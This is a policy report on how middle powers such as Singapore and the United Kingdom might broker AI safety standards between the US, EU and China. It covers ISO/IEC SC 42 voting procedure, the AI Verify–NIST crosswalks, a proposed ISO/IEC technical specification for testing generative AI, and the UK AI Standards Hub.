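# Middle powers as brokers in AI safety standardization

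## How AI safety standards are made and what a broker would do

AI safety standards are technical documents that describe how to identify, test for or limit harm from an AI system. Committees of company engineers, officials and academics write them, and most people encounter a standard only when a customer requires compliance in a contract or a government cites it in law. The United States, China and the European Union, called "camps" here, each have their own approach to AI rules and standards and want different things from these documents. Five smaller states, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Canada, take part in much of the same standards work. They may be able to carry safety proposals between camps, or they may end up part of one.

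A formal standard is a document that a recognized standards body has approved under its own voting rules. Compliance is usually voluntary, but governments can adopt or adapt standards into law, as Kerry (2024) notes in *Small yards, big tents*, a Brookings Institution analysis. Differing national standards can act as barriers to trade, so the World Trade Organization encourages its members to use international ones.

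### From proposal to published standard

The main international forum for AI standards is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are countries, each represented by one national standards body, such as the British Standards Institution or the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). A country can join as a participating member (P-member), which must vote and contribute, or as an observing member (O-member), which receives the papers and may comment. In September 2025, the committee had 49 P-members and 26 O-members, had published 40 documents and was working on 61 more (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *SC 42 Business Plan 2025*, 2025).

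ANSI runs the secretariat, and the American chair, Wael Diab, has a term that runs until the end of 2027. The working groups draft the standards, and their leaders, called convenors, come from several countries. In 2025 a Chinese convenor led the group on computational methods, a Japanese convenor led the group on use cases, and two British convenors led the joint group on testing. Convenors must set aside their national position, so the role gives their country a good view of the work and some influence over its pace, but no extra vote.

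Much of what SC 42 has published concerns how organizations manage AI. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system, and a companion document from 2025 sets requirements for the firms that audit such systems. Newer projects are closer to safety in the narrow sense and cover AI incident reporting, the risks of generative AI and the testing of AI systems.

The rules of procedure are in the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1. In May, ISO (2026) told its members that a single new edition would apply from 5 October 2026 and replace, among other texts, the separate supplement for JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42. The thresholds below come from that edition, ISO/IEC (2026).

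A project starts with a new-work ballot. A national body can propose a project, and so can an outside organization with "category A" liaison status, which the European Commission and the OECD both hold in SC 42. The proposer must nominate a project leader and supply at least an outline of the text. P-members then have twelve weeks to vote, or eight if the chair shortens the period. Two-thirds of those voting must agree. Abstentions do not count, nor does a no vote without written reasons. In a committee of SC 42's size, at least five of the countries that voted yes must commit experts to the work. If the vote succeeds but fewer than five offer experts, the proposer can ask for one further ballot, lasting four weeks, to find the rest.

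Meeting the five-country rule shows that a project has people to do the work, but five close allies could meet it without any rivals taking part.

The experts, acting in a personal capacity, next write a working draft by consensus. The secretariat then circulates a committee draft, and the national bodies send in comments over eight to sixteen weeks. Normally the chair decides without a vote whether consensus exists, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". Such opposition must be heard, but it is not a veto. If the chair is in doubt, a two-thirds vote of P-members can settle the matter.

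An International Standard then goes through two formal votes, the enquiry and the final approval. Every national body in ISO or IEC may vote in both, even if it does not belong to SC 42. If the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes, the committee can skip the final vote. Committees use a Technical Specification, which follows a shorter route, when a subject is still developing or when a draft standard has failed to win enough votes. Like a full standard, a Technical Specification may contain requirements.

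| Step | International Standard | Technical Specification |
|---|---|---|
| New-work ballot | Two-thirds of P-members voting; experts from five P-members | Same |
| Working draft | Consensus in the working group | Same |
| Committee draft | Comments for 8 to 16 weeks; the chair may omit the stage | Optional |
| Enquiry vote | 12 weeks; two-thirds of P-member votes in favour and at most a quarter of all votes negative | None |
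| Final vote | 6 weeks; same two thresholds | 8 weeks; two-thirds of P-members voting |
| Time limit | 36 months to reach approval, with one extension of up to 12 months | 36 months |

If all 49 P-members voted on a draft International Standard and nobody else did, thirteen reasoned objections would defeat it, because thirteen is more than a quarter of 49. Defeating a draft Technical Specification would take seventeen, which would leave fewer than two-thirds in favour. The United States and China have one vote each, so neither can stop a text alone at the ballot. The European Union has more potential votes because each of its 27 member states has a national body, although the European Commission itself attends without a vote.

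The Technical Specification is the easier target for a broker, but ISO and IEC allow competing specifications with different technical solutions, so long as none conflicts with an existing International Standard. Two camps that cannot agree may therefore each publish their own method.

SC 42's testing series illustrates the procedure. National bodies voted on the final draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), an overview of how to test AI systems, from 9 June to 4 August 2025, and ISO/IEC published it as a Technical Specification that November. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, on red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails), entered the work programme on 15 April 2025. Its scope ranges from terminology and attack vectors to methods for planning and carrying out an assessment. It will provide guidance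 and will also be a Technical Specification. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body, the joint testing group with the two British convenors is responsible for drafting Part 7. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* covers text systems built on generative AI and treats safety as one component of quality.

### Other places where safety content is written

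Three recognized bodies write European standards. CEN, which covers general subjects, and CENELEC, which covers electrotechnical ones, run a joint AI committee called JTC 21. It dates from 2021 and has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The third body, ETSI, began with telecommunications and also writes cybersecurity standards. European standards are voluntary, but following one can become the normal way to comply with a law. When the European Commission requests a standard in support of a law and accepts the result, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities assume that its product meets the matching legal requirement.

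JTC 21 and SC 42 already have a direct channel, the Vienna Agreement, which lets the European and international bodies develop texts together. In 2022, SC 42 set up an ad hoc group to consider which JTC 21 projects might suit joint development, and it renewed the group in April 2023 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). SC 42 has also planned a joint ballot with JTC 21 and an IEC committee for one series, on AI in the safety functions of machinery and other equipment. Any middle power that claims to have brought a text from SC 42 into Europe must therefore show that it did something that would not have happened through this channel anyway.

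ANSI votes for the United States in SC 42. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, has no vote there but exerts influence through its own publications, such as the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, and by convening American companies and researchers. In China, the Standardization Administration leads the system, and national technical committees write the documents. The most important committee for safety is TC260, which handles cybersecurity. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are governments, whereas ISO and IEC work through national standards bodies, some of them private. A proposal can move among all these bodies, and its legal force may change each time.

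### What the three camps want

The European Union sets safety duties in law and relies on standards for the technical detail. Its AI Act of 2024 sets obligations for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and heavier ones for those that carry "systemic risk". A Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives developers of these models a way to show compliance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU with nineteen other jurisdictions outside the United States and China, and finds that only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. It also reports the analyst Anton Leicht's view that the EU has repeatedly delayed the Act's implementation and that enforcement against frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, is politically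 fragile. European delegates still have a strong reason to ask for precise requirements that an outsider can check, because companies will use the standards to prove that they have obeyed the law.

In the American standards system, as Kerry described it in 2024, companies and other interested parties lead, while the government convenes and takes part. Since then the federal government has narrowed what it means by safety. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the White House asked that centre to test frontier models for national-security risks, told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework, and promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. American delegates can therefore support tests for weapons and cyber risks while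 opposing a broad list of social harms. Binding rules exist at state level, and California's do not always agree with federal policy. The state's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 places duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and ties those duties to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". Schwab and colleagues note that neither term has a direct counterpart in EU law.

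The Chinese state leads standardization through its ministries and the Standardization Administration, while industry does most of the drafting. Kerry found two aims in Chinese strategy, to participate more in international bodies and to promote standards that suit Chinese interests. Recent Chinese documents define safety broadly. The second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in September 2025, covers loss of human control over AI as well as misuse and technical faults. A national standard for generative AI services, in force since November 2025, also counts content that violates "core socialist values" as a risk. In July 2025, China set out a Global AI Governance Action Plan that supports the work of ISO, IEC and the ITU, and a year later it led the founding of WAICO, an AI cooperation organization in Shanghai.

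The disagreement is sharpest over which harms belong in a standard, whether its clauses should be binding, and who may see the evidence. Agreement on testing methods looks more likely. Officials in Washington, Brussels and Beijing who disagree about political content can all use a reliable test of whether a model helps with a cyberattack. This is an inference from their separate policies, and none of the three has promised to accept a common method.

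### Which states count as middle powers

International-relations scholars have never agreed on a definition of "middle power". Some look at military and economic strength, others at regional influence, conduct in international organizations, or how a state describes itself. Writers on AI have narrowed the term. Leicht uses it for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues object that this leaves out countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil, whose draft laws matter for other reasons. They define an AI middle power as a country that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation affects how others deploy AI models.

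In this report, a "middle power" is an advanced economy that hosts no frontier AI developer but has influence as a market, rule-maker or convener. The criterion of having no frontier developer comes from Schwab and colleagues. The focus on advanced economies comes from Leicht, and is kept because all five countries in the comparison are rich and have well-staffed standards bodies. Canada and the United Kingdom are borderline cases. Canada has Cohere, which trains its own general-purpose models, though Schwab and colleagues place it below their threshold on estimated computing power. The United Kingdom hosts Google DeepMind's head office, so it meets the definition only if DeepMind is attributed to its American parent company.

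Schwab and colleagues include the European Union among their middle powers, which is reasonable on their criterion because the leading French developer, Mistral AI, also falls below their line. The classification would be unhelpful in a study of brokerage, because the EU is one of the camps between which a broker would work. It has its own AI law, its own standards bodies and a large group of national votes in SC 42, and the other camps must decide whether to accept European requirements.

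Leicht argues that middle powers' attempts to constrain frontier AI development through domestic law were always marginal and have become counterproductive, and that these states would do better to govern how people use AI models. Schwab and colleagues are less pessimistic, but their figures partly support him. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they mapped are in binding law, and almost every evaluation body they examined lacks the power to act on its findings. They conclude that middle powers cannot individually write treaties to bind the frontier laboratories, but can build the "operational machinery" around such agreements. Standards are a large part of that machinery. This is an opportunity, but their data do not show that any state has used it to bring rival camps together.

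A broker may also be unnecessary. If European rules spread by themselves, as the EU's data-protection law did, companies will follow them everywhere and the other camps will adjust. The literature that Schwab and colleagues review includes opposing arguments about whether this will happen. Christoph argues that an AI developer can keep one model for the whole world and vary only the paperwork for each market, so European requirements need not spread. In that case, differences among the camps will last and a broker will have work to do. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself and that separate versions for each market would cost too much. If that is right, at least for the largest models, much of the common content may come directly from the EU.

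### What a broker does

A broker carries proposals between rival camps and gets at least two of them to accept a common text, method or test. Several related activities can look like brokering to outsiders.

A country acts as a broker only if something passes between the camps that otherwise would not have. Hosting a meeting, copying a rule and joining an ally do not meet this test on their own. SC 42 has held plenary meetings in Tokyo and Seoul, and a host can choose speakers and make introductions, but the camps may still exchange nothing new. A government that writes European requirements into its own law extends their reach but asks nothing of Washington or Beijing. A country that votes for American drafts because it belongs to Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains, strengthens one camp. All three activities can be useful to safety. They can also come before real mediation,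 since a country that has hosted the experts and knows the European text well is in a better position to propose a compromise.

Four questions separate these activities in the cases that follow. They are this reference's own yardsticks and not an established test.

- Access: do rival camps take part?
- Content: did the broker change the safety content?
- Acceptance: did at least two camps accept the result?
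- Independence: could the broker refuse one camp and keep its role?

In an invented example, a middle power proposes a Technical Specification on red teaming with this clause: "Before release, testers who did not build the system shall attack it and record every harmful answer." The proposal passes the new-work ballot, and American, European and Chinese experts join the drafting. The Americans want "should" in place of "shall", and want "harmful" to mean help with weapons and cyberattacks. The Europeans want "harmful" to include discrimination, and want records that a regulator can inspect. The Chinese want it to include illegal content, and will not send test records abroad.

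The proposer returns with a new text: "Before release, testers who did not build the system shall attack it by the methods in Annex A and record each failure. The organization shall state which harms it tested for and keep the record for the competent authority." All countries would now share the same test methods, but each could choose its own list of harms and its own inspector. The revision drops the safety requirement to test for particular harms and adds one to use fixed methods.

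The case passes the access test because rivals did the drafting together. Without the Chinese experts, the work might still have been good, but it would have counted only as cooperation between the other two camps. The case also passes the content test, provided the middle power that made the proposal also came up with the change. If the Europeans had written the second version and the middle power had only read it out, the Europeans would deserve the credit.

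Acceptance requires more than a successful ballot. If all 49 P-members voted, the specification would pass by 33 votes to 16 even with the American and Chinese national bodies both opposed, but the brokerage would have failed. If instead JTC 21 adopted the text as a European standard, China made it a national one, and the United States ignored it, the brokerage would have succeeded, because acceptance by two camps is enough. Voting for the specification but never using it would be a weaker form of acceptance. ANSI, which casts the American vote, is a private organization, so its vote in favour would not commit the White House.

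Independence comes last because pressure often starts only when a text begins to matter. Washington might tell the proposer to drop Annex A or lose access to advanced chips. If the proposer gives way, it may still produce a text, but Beijing will see that it puts Washington's interests first. If it refuses and both sides keep working with it, it has shown its independence. If a country never faces such a demand, its independence remains unproven.

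Outsiders can answer some of these questions more easily than others. Membership lists and published standards are available to the public, but SC 42's working documents require a login, and the Directives provide for ballot results to go to the national bodies without requiring wider publication. To establish who changed a clause, a researcher often has to rely on a published scope, a comparison of two public versions, or the account of a government with an interest in claiming credit. Claims that a broker influenced a standard's content therefore need the most checking.

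## Singapore: AI Verify mappings and a proposed ISO/IEC testing standard

Singapore's government builds tools for testing AI systems and tries to persuade other countries to accept the methods behind them. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes the country's digital industries and regulates telecommunications and media, does most of this work. IMDA and NIST have published two tables that match Singapore's testing framework, AI Verify, with American guidance. Singapore has also proposed an SC 42 project on testing generative AI. This project is a better test of whether Singapore acts as a broker than the tables are, because it is open to all three camps and the tables involve only one.

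### AI Verify and its Foundation

AI Verify is a voluntary testing framework with a software toolkit. IMDA and Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission announced it in May 2022. A company uses it to examine its own AI system and to show the results to customers or other interested parties. The Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, describes the contents in FPF's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*. There are eleven principles in five groups:

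- transparency about the use of AI;
- explainability and reproducibility;
- safety, security and robustness;
- fairness and data governance;
- accountability, human oversight, and inclusive growth with social and environmental well-being.

Each principle has its own criteria, and the company works through them with process checks and technical tests. In a process check, staff record what the organization has done, such as whether it assessed the system's risks. In a technical test, the software measures the model. A fairness test, for example, can compare how often the model makes mistakes about different groups. Safety in AI Verify means assessing impacts and risks, and making sure the company has found and reduced the known risks.

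A company can run the AI Verify tests on its own premises or bring in an outside tester. Nobody passes or fails, because IMDA and the data protection commission chose not to set ethical thresholds. Two companies can therefore both complete the tests with very different fairness results. The two agencies released the code as open source and hoped that testers around the world would gradually settle on workable standards for each industry.

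The first version of the framework suited models that learn from labelled examples, such as one that sorts loan applications into "approve" and "reject", but IMDA had not designed it for generative AI. In 2025 the agency revised it to cover both.

The AI Verify Foundation oversees the development and use of the framework. Its projects with IMDA have moved from software towards a market for testing services, as its news releases show. Project Moonshot is an open-source toolkit for evaluating large language models, the text-generating models behind chatbots, and focuses on bias and harmful content. More than 30 organizations took part in the Global AI Assurance Pilot between March and May 2025, in which specialist firms tested other companies' generative AI applications. The Global AI Assurance Sandbox continues these pairings and lets the testing firms refine their methods on real products.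 The Foundation has since begun to accredit testing firms, which must show technical competence, operational readiness and sound finances.

Companies and associations can join the Foundation at different levels. IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say* includes statements from Google and Aicadium, the AI centre of the Singaporean state investor Temasek. The Analytics & AI Association of the Philippines appears in the AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say*. These names do not show who owns or funds the Foundation, or whether any Chinese company belongs to it. These facts would matter for brokerage. If American companies provided most of the funding, for instance, a Chinese expert could reasonably regard the Foundation's tools as American.

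### How the mappings to NIST's framework work

A crosswalk is a table that maps the requirements of one framework onto those of another. IMDA and NIST published their first in October 2023, under the Singapore–U.S. Partnership for Growth and Innovation. IMDA (2023) said the aim was to harmonize governance frameworks so that companies spend less on meeting several sets of requirements.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and the crosswalk divides them into 19 categories. The left-hand column contains the NIST categories and the right-hand column the matching parts of AI Verify. The first category, GOVERN 1, concerns an organization's policies and procedures for dealing with AI risks. They should be in place, transparent and effectively implemented. NIST (2023) matches it with these entries:

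| Section of AI Verify | Whole criteria | Single processes |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | none | 1.1.1 |
| Reproducibility | none | 3.2.1, 3.11.1, 3.14.1 |
| Safety | none | 4.1.1, 4.3.1 |
| Security | 5.5, 5.7 | 5.4.1 |
| Robustness | 6.5 | 6.1.1 |
| Fairness | 7.2, 7.7, 7.8 | none |
| Data governance | none | 8.3.1 |
| Human agency and oversight | none | 10.1.2 |
| Organisational considerations | 12.1 | none |

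The first number in each reference stands for the section, the second for a criterion within it, and the third for a single process. Safety 4.1.1 is one process under the first safety criterion. Security 5.5 has no third number, which means every process under that criterion is relevant. Sections 1 to 11 correspond to the eleven principles, and section 12 covers organizational matters.

If an American customer asks a Singaporean company how it meets GOVERN 1, the company can find the matching row of the mapping table and send its AI Verify records for the 17 entries listed there. This saves the company a second round of paperwork. The customer must still judge whether the records amount to policies that work in practice, since the table contains only reference numbers.

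One AI Verify process can map to several NIST categories. Accountability 9.1.1, for example, appears under both GOVERN 4 (team culture) and GOVERN 5 (engagement with outsiders). According to FPF, this happens because NIST wrote a framework for managing risk across an organization, while IMDA wrote one for testing a system and the practices around it.

The 2023 crosswalk leaves out AI Verify's technical tests because NIST's framework has no software toolkit, so the tests had no counterpart. The test results can still be useful to a company that follows the framework. For example, NIST suggests explaining a system by showing which features of the data mattered most to its output, and AI Verify's explainability test produces this kind of information.

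In May 2025 IMDA and NIST published a second crosswalk, which maps AI Verify to NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 companion to the risk framework. The Profile lists suggested actions for handling risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. NIST (2025) matches more than 200 of these actions individually with AI Verify processes, whereas the first crosswalk covered only 19 broad categories. IMDA also appears to have expanded its own framework between the two crosswalks, judging by the numbering, with the last safety criterion going from 4.6 to 4.10 and the last security criterion from 5.7 to 5.14.

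The Foundation wrote that the new table "reaffirms the alignment between our two countries' AI governance frameworks". Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, said it would help companies meet their AI safety obligations in both countries. "Obligations" is a strong word here, since neither framework is compulsory. A contract or some other rule may require a company to follow one of them, but the table itself creates no duty.

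### Why overlap does not prove equal strictness

A match in a crosswalk means that two frameworks cover the same subject, but one may demand more effort than the other. For example, one hypothetical rule might read, "The company shall assess the risk of harmful output before release," and another, "An independent tester shall assess the risk of harmful output before release and after every update, and the company shall withhold a system that fails." A crosswalk could fairly put them in the same row. A company that obeyed the second rule would also satisfy the first, but one that obeyed only the first could fall far short of the second.

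The 2025 table matches a single AI Verify process, Accountability 9.10.1, with 19 NIST actions. The process could cover all 19 completely only if they required much the same thing, and then NIST would hardly have listed them separately. Some of the matches must therefore be partial, but the table does not distinguish them from complete ones.

The rows also follow NIST's order, so they show which parts of AI Verify help with American guidance but not what else AI Verify contains. The second crosswalk has no entry for reproducibility, one of AI Verify's eleven principles, and only one for human oversight.

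A crosswalk can also become outdated. GOVERN 3 covers workforce diversity and inclusion, and the 2023 table links it to AI Verify's sections on fairness and inclusive growth, among others. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove diversity from the risk framework. If NIST rewrites GOVERN 3, the match will change even if Singapore changes nothing. IMDA can also revise AI Verify, as it did in 2025.

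Singapore may have had some influence on the safety content of NIST's framework. FPF notes that NIST was still holding public working groups on the framework when AI Verify came out in 2022, and that the two agencies began working together from then on. But FPF does not report any clause that NIST changed because of Singapore, and a crosswalk by its nature changes neither document.

The Foundation has announced two AI Verify crosswalks, both with NIST. The announcements do not show whether similar mappings exist to ISO/IEC 42001, EU rules or a Chinese standard. EnterpriseSG, Singapore's agency for business development, leads a programme for national adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 and accreditation under it, but this does not show how AI Verify compares with the standard.

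NIST has published crosswalks from its own framework to ISO/IEC 23894 (a standard on AI risk management), the OECD's recommendation on AI and the proposed EU AI Act. AI Verify cannot reliably be mapped to European law through NIST, because an AI Verify process and a European clause may overlap with different parts of the same NIST category and have nothing in common. The European crosswalk also covers the draft of the Act rather than the law adopted in 2024.

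NIST made this link itself, which also weakens any claim that Washington and Brussels needed Singapore to connect their frameworks. The AI Verify crosswalks are useful cooperation with one side. They could contribute to brokerage if European or Chinese authorities published a similar table with IMDA and accepted the same test records.

### What ISO/IEC 42119-8 would standardize

Singapore's other project is ISO/IEC 42119-8, part of SC 42's series on testing AI. It covers systems that generate text from written prompts, such as chatbots, summarizing tools and programs that write code. IMDA and EnterpriseSG say in a joint press release, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), that the proposed standard will make test results easier to reproduce and compare.

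The British Standards Institution (BSI), which posted the proposal for public comment, explains it more fully. According to BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, testers currently use inconsistent methods, and companies are asking for a common approach. It names false statements by the model ("hallucination"), toxic content, misinformation, bias and the disclosure of sensitive data as risks. It also mentions misuse, but it has no separate category for weapons or cyberattacks, the risks that matter most to the current American administration.

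The proposal covers two main methods, benchmarking and red teaming. To benchmark its chatbot, a bank might ask it 1,000 fixed questions and score the answers against criteria chosen in advance. Another laboratory can repeat the test and compare the scores. In red teaming, a tester might try to make the chatbot reveal another customer's balance, changing approach after each refusal. This can uncover a weakness that fixed questions would miss, but a second tester may find a different one. The proposal treats the methods as complementary and would describe the advantages and limits of each.

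Part 8 restricts red teaming to attacks made through prompts. It leaves out data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs that data from the model's behaviour. The stated reason is that governments and companies mostly do prompt-based red teaming at present. The restriction makes the task manageable, but a system could do well under Part 8 and still be open to other kinds of attack. Part 8 is also limited to text, so it could miss harm done by an AI agent that books flights or changes files while its written answers look harmless.

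The document would specify what a tester must cover and how to approach the evaluation, but its most consequential choice is not to set quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. Suppose that a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in every 1,000, and that each prompt is an independent trial. The chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* prompts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent for 50 prompts and about 99 per cent for 5,000. Two laboratories could therefore follow the same qualitative method with different numbers of prompts and reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot. If the final text requires testers to report how many prompts they used, readers will at least be able to see the difference.

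There are good reasons to leave the numbers out. A sensible amount of testing for a shopping assistant would be too little for a medical one, and models change faster than committees can revise standards. Rival camps can also agree on a method more easily when each can decide how much testing is enough. The omission would probably cause problems for European regulators, who need requirements that an outsider can check. They might have to add their own thresholds before the standard could support a law.

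Part 8 draws on Singapore's domestic work. The two agencies name the AI Verify toolkit, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox and a "Starter Kit" for testing applications built on large language models. The proposal itself also mentions Moonshot alongside the British AI safety institute's testing tool, Inspect, and cites a red-teaming guide from Japan's institute and joint tests by several countries' institutes. All of these come from Singapore and its partners, and the proposal cites no Chinese tool or guide.

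Part 8 will take some of its content from other SC 42 projects. It is to build on Part 7, the general guidance on red teaming. South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute proposed Part 7 and provides its editor, according to Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness*. Part 8 is also to rely on ISO/IEC 23282, a planned standard for evaluating systems that process human language. Under the proposal, the Part 8 project is to coordinate closely with the group responsible for that standard to prevent overlapping or conflicting texts. The length of this passage in the proposal suggests that somebody had raised the problem, though it may just reflect careful drafting.

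IMDA and EnterpriseSG, the sponsors of Part 8, call it the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI systems. That claim depends on a narrow reading of "its kind". Part 7 entered the work programme earlier and applies to all types of AI, including generative systems. SC 42 also had projects under way on the risks of generative AI and the quality of its output. Part 8 is more specific than these because it explains how to assess text systems in particular and would contain requirements as well as guidance.

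### How far the project has got

The press release of 20 April 2026 speaks of a "new proposed standard", which makes the project sound younger than it was. Public entries from several standards bodies give this sequence:

- 10 June 2025: voting closed on the proposal for new work, according to the Serbian standards body (ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*).
- 12 September 2025: the project began, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*.
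- 20 to 24 April 2026: SC 42 met in Singapore, with Part 8 among the subjects for discussion.
- June 2026: ISO still listed the project at stage 20.00, which means that the committee had registered it as new work.

The proposal had therefore gone to a vote ten months before the Singapore meeting. Rajah & Tann Asia, a law firm, lists it as "ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8", where AWI means "approved work item" and TS means "technical specification". According to ISO's own page, both labels are correct and a working group has prepared a draft. What the press release calls an "international standard" is thus a planned Technical Specification. If the committee gets the 36 months that the current Directives allow, counted from September 2025, it has until about September 2028.

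Under the ballot rules, at least five countries must have offered experts, but the public entries do not name them. The entries also do not show how China, the United States or the European countries voted, who edits the text, or what anyone disputed, and outsiders cannot consult the drafts to find out. The proposer's identity rests on Singapore's account, because BSI's posting does not name a proposer. There is no particular reason to doubt that account, and the mention of Moonshot is consistent with it, but the law firm's note follows the press release almost word for word, so it is not independent confirmation.

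The missing record might resemble an earlier set of minutes, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), which lists objections by country. At that meeting, in October 2024, the United Kingdom and the United States objected to a ballot on a machine-learning proposal with a Chinese editor. The same two countries, along with Australia and Germany, objected to a ballot on a proposal about the quality of generative AI output, which had an Indian editor. SC 42 sent both proposals to a ballot anyway. When it created the testing series to which Part 8 now belongs, nobody objected and only Germany abstained. Testing may therefore have been less contentious than some other subjects, but that vote was on setting up the series, before Part 8 existed.

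The same resolutions re-appointed more than twenty project editors, two of them from China and none from Singapore. The list does not cover every project, so Singapore may have had editors on others, but it suggests that leading a testing project was a considerable step up for Singapore.

Part 8 has contributors besides Singapore. MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium that develops benchmarks, says it is working on the project and describes it as an attempt to define what makes a benchmark useful. SC 42 approved a category A liaison with MLCommons in October 2024, which lets the consortium take part in the technical work without a vote. MLCommons has experience with its own safety benchmark, AILuminate, and an interest in the result, since the two published parts of the testing series already cite its benchmarks as examples.

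A country that shares the drafting can still be a broker, because brokers can combine other people's ideas, but sharing makes credit harder to assign. Once ISO and IEC publish the specification, anyone can compare it with the proposal that BSI posted. If the final version gained, say, a rule on reporting prompts or a new list of harms, a researcher could then look for the country that asked for it. Current evidence shows that Singapore started a project that rivals can join, but it is unknown whether Singapore has changed a clause to bring two of them together.

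No camp has accepted the method yet, because there is no finished specification to adopt. A vote in favour of starting work commits a country to very little. A European or Chinese standard based on Part 8, or American test guidance that refers to it, would be stronger evidence of acceptance. Singapore's government is already using the project in its diplomacy. In July 2026, Teo cited the work with ISO and IEC as one way her country builds trust in AI (*Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's intervention at the Global Dialogue*).

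### The April 2026 plenary and training for ASEAN

The Singapore meeting was SC 42's seventeenth plenary and its first in a member state of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The organizers, IMDA and EnterpriseSG, said on the opening day that they expected more than 35 national bodies and more than 250 experts, and named China, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Germany and France among the countries taking part. Rival camps were therefore present, but attendance does not show who helped to draft Part 8, because a plenary deals with the whole SC 42 programme. The joint testing group, whose convenors are British, is responsible for that drafting.

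*Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework* (Galvez, 2026) reports that officials also used the week to call for earlier standards and warn about gaps in testing. They said adoption would depend on credible certification and wide participation. On 21 April, more than 250 people attended an AI Verify Foundation event for standard-setters, officials and companies, according to the Foundation's *AI Assurance Exchange*. The event's panels were to discuss gaps in AI standards, the region's needs, and how the Sandbox could put standards into practice.

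Singapore also has a commercial interest in the standard. It accredits firms that test AI, and those firms would find more customers abroad if foreign buyers recognized the method. EnterpriseSG's job is to help businesses grow, and it treats standards as one way to do that. A commercial motive can make a country a better broker, because a small trading state loses business when large markets demand different tests. It can also lead the country to prefer a method that suits its own tools. The published specification will show whether testers can follow it equally well with software from elsewhere.

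The plenary also included two training workshops. ISO ran one for national standards bodies and policymakers from 15 countries on using AI standards in practice. IMDA and EnterpriseSG held a foundational workshop with ANSI, the American standards institute, to build ASEAN member states' skills in AI standards. Within ASEAN, Singapore leads the working group on AI governance and is the lead member for AI in a group on digital trade standards.

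Training matters in SC 42 because influence depends on people who know the procedure. If more ASEAN states send well-prepared delegates, Southeast Asia will have more say over the texts, and Singapore may find it easier to gather votes and experts for its proposals.

Partnering with ANSI fits an American alignment, since ANSI casts the American vote in SC 42 and the White House wants to counter Chinese influence in such bodies. The press release mentions no similar workshop with China's Standardization Administration. With the two NIST crosswalks as well, Singapore has closer documented ties to American institutions than to Chinese ones in this field.

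A more ordinary explanation is also possible: ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat, so its staff know the committee's procedures well and are obvious people to teach them. The two agencies published neither a syllabus nor a list of participants. If the course covered ballots, comments and deadlines, it would be as useful for opposing an American proposal as for supporting one. If it presented NIST's framework as the model to follow, the case for alignment would be stronger. The ASEAN countries' later votes, especially on proposals where Washington and Beijing disagree, would be better evidence than the trainer's identity.

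## The United Kingdom: the AI Standards Hub and a security code taken into European standards

The United Kingdom has gone further than Singapore in one respect, because a text its government wrote is now a European Standard. The government published the text in January 2025 as a code of practice on AI cyber security, and European standards bodies adopted it that December with its requirements almost unchanged. In February 2025, the government refused to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris and took the word "safety" out of its AI institute's name. Critics saw both decisions as moves towards Washington. British standards work is thus aligned with Europe, even though British diplomacy seems to be moving closer to the United States.

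### The AI Standards Hub

Three organizations run the AI Standards Hub: BSI; the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI; and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which specializes in measurement. They started it as a pilot in 2022 as part of the government's National AI Strategy, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) supports it.

The Hub's website has a searchable database of AI standards, training material, and a forum for people who work on standards. A small company that sells recruitment software could use it to look up standards on bias, see which are still in draft, and learn how to join a BSI committee. The partners also do research, which the Hub describes as landscape surveys, gap analyses and policy recommendations.

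The *AI Standards Hub pilot evaluation report* (Oxford Information Labs, 2023) concludes that the Hub had made more people aware of AI standards and had become a "signposting and learning tool". This is a more modest role than NPL's heading for the work, "Shaping global standards for AI", suggests. Nearly 70 per cent of survey respondents agreed that the Hub was already helping the British AI community to influence and engage with standards, but because that statement combined influence with engagement, someone who had only attended a webinar could reasonably have agreed.

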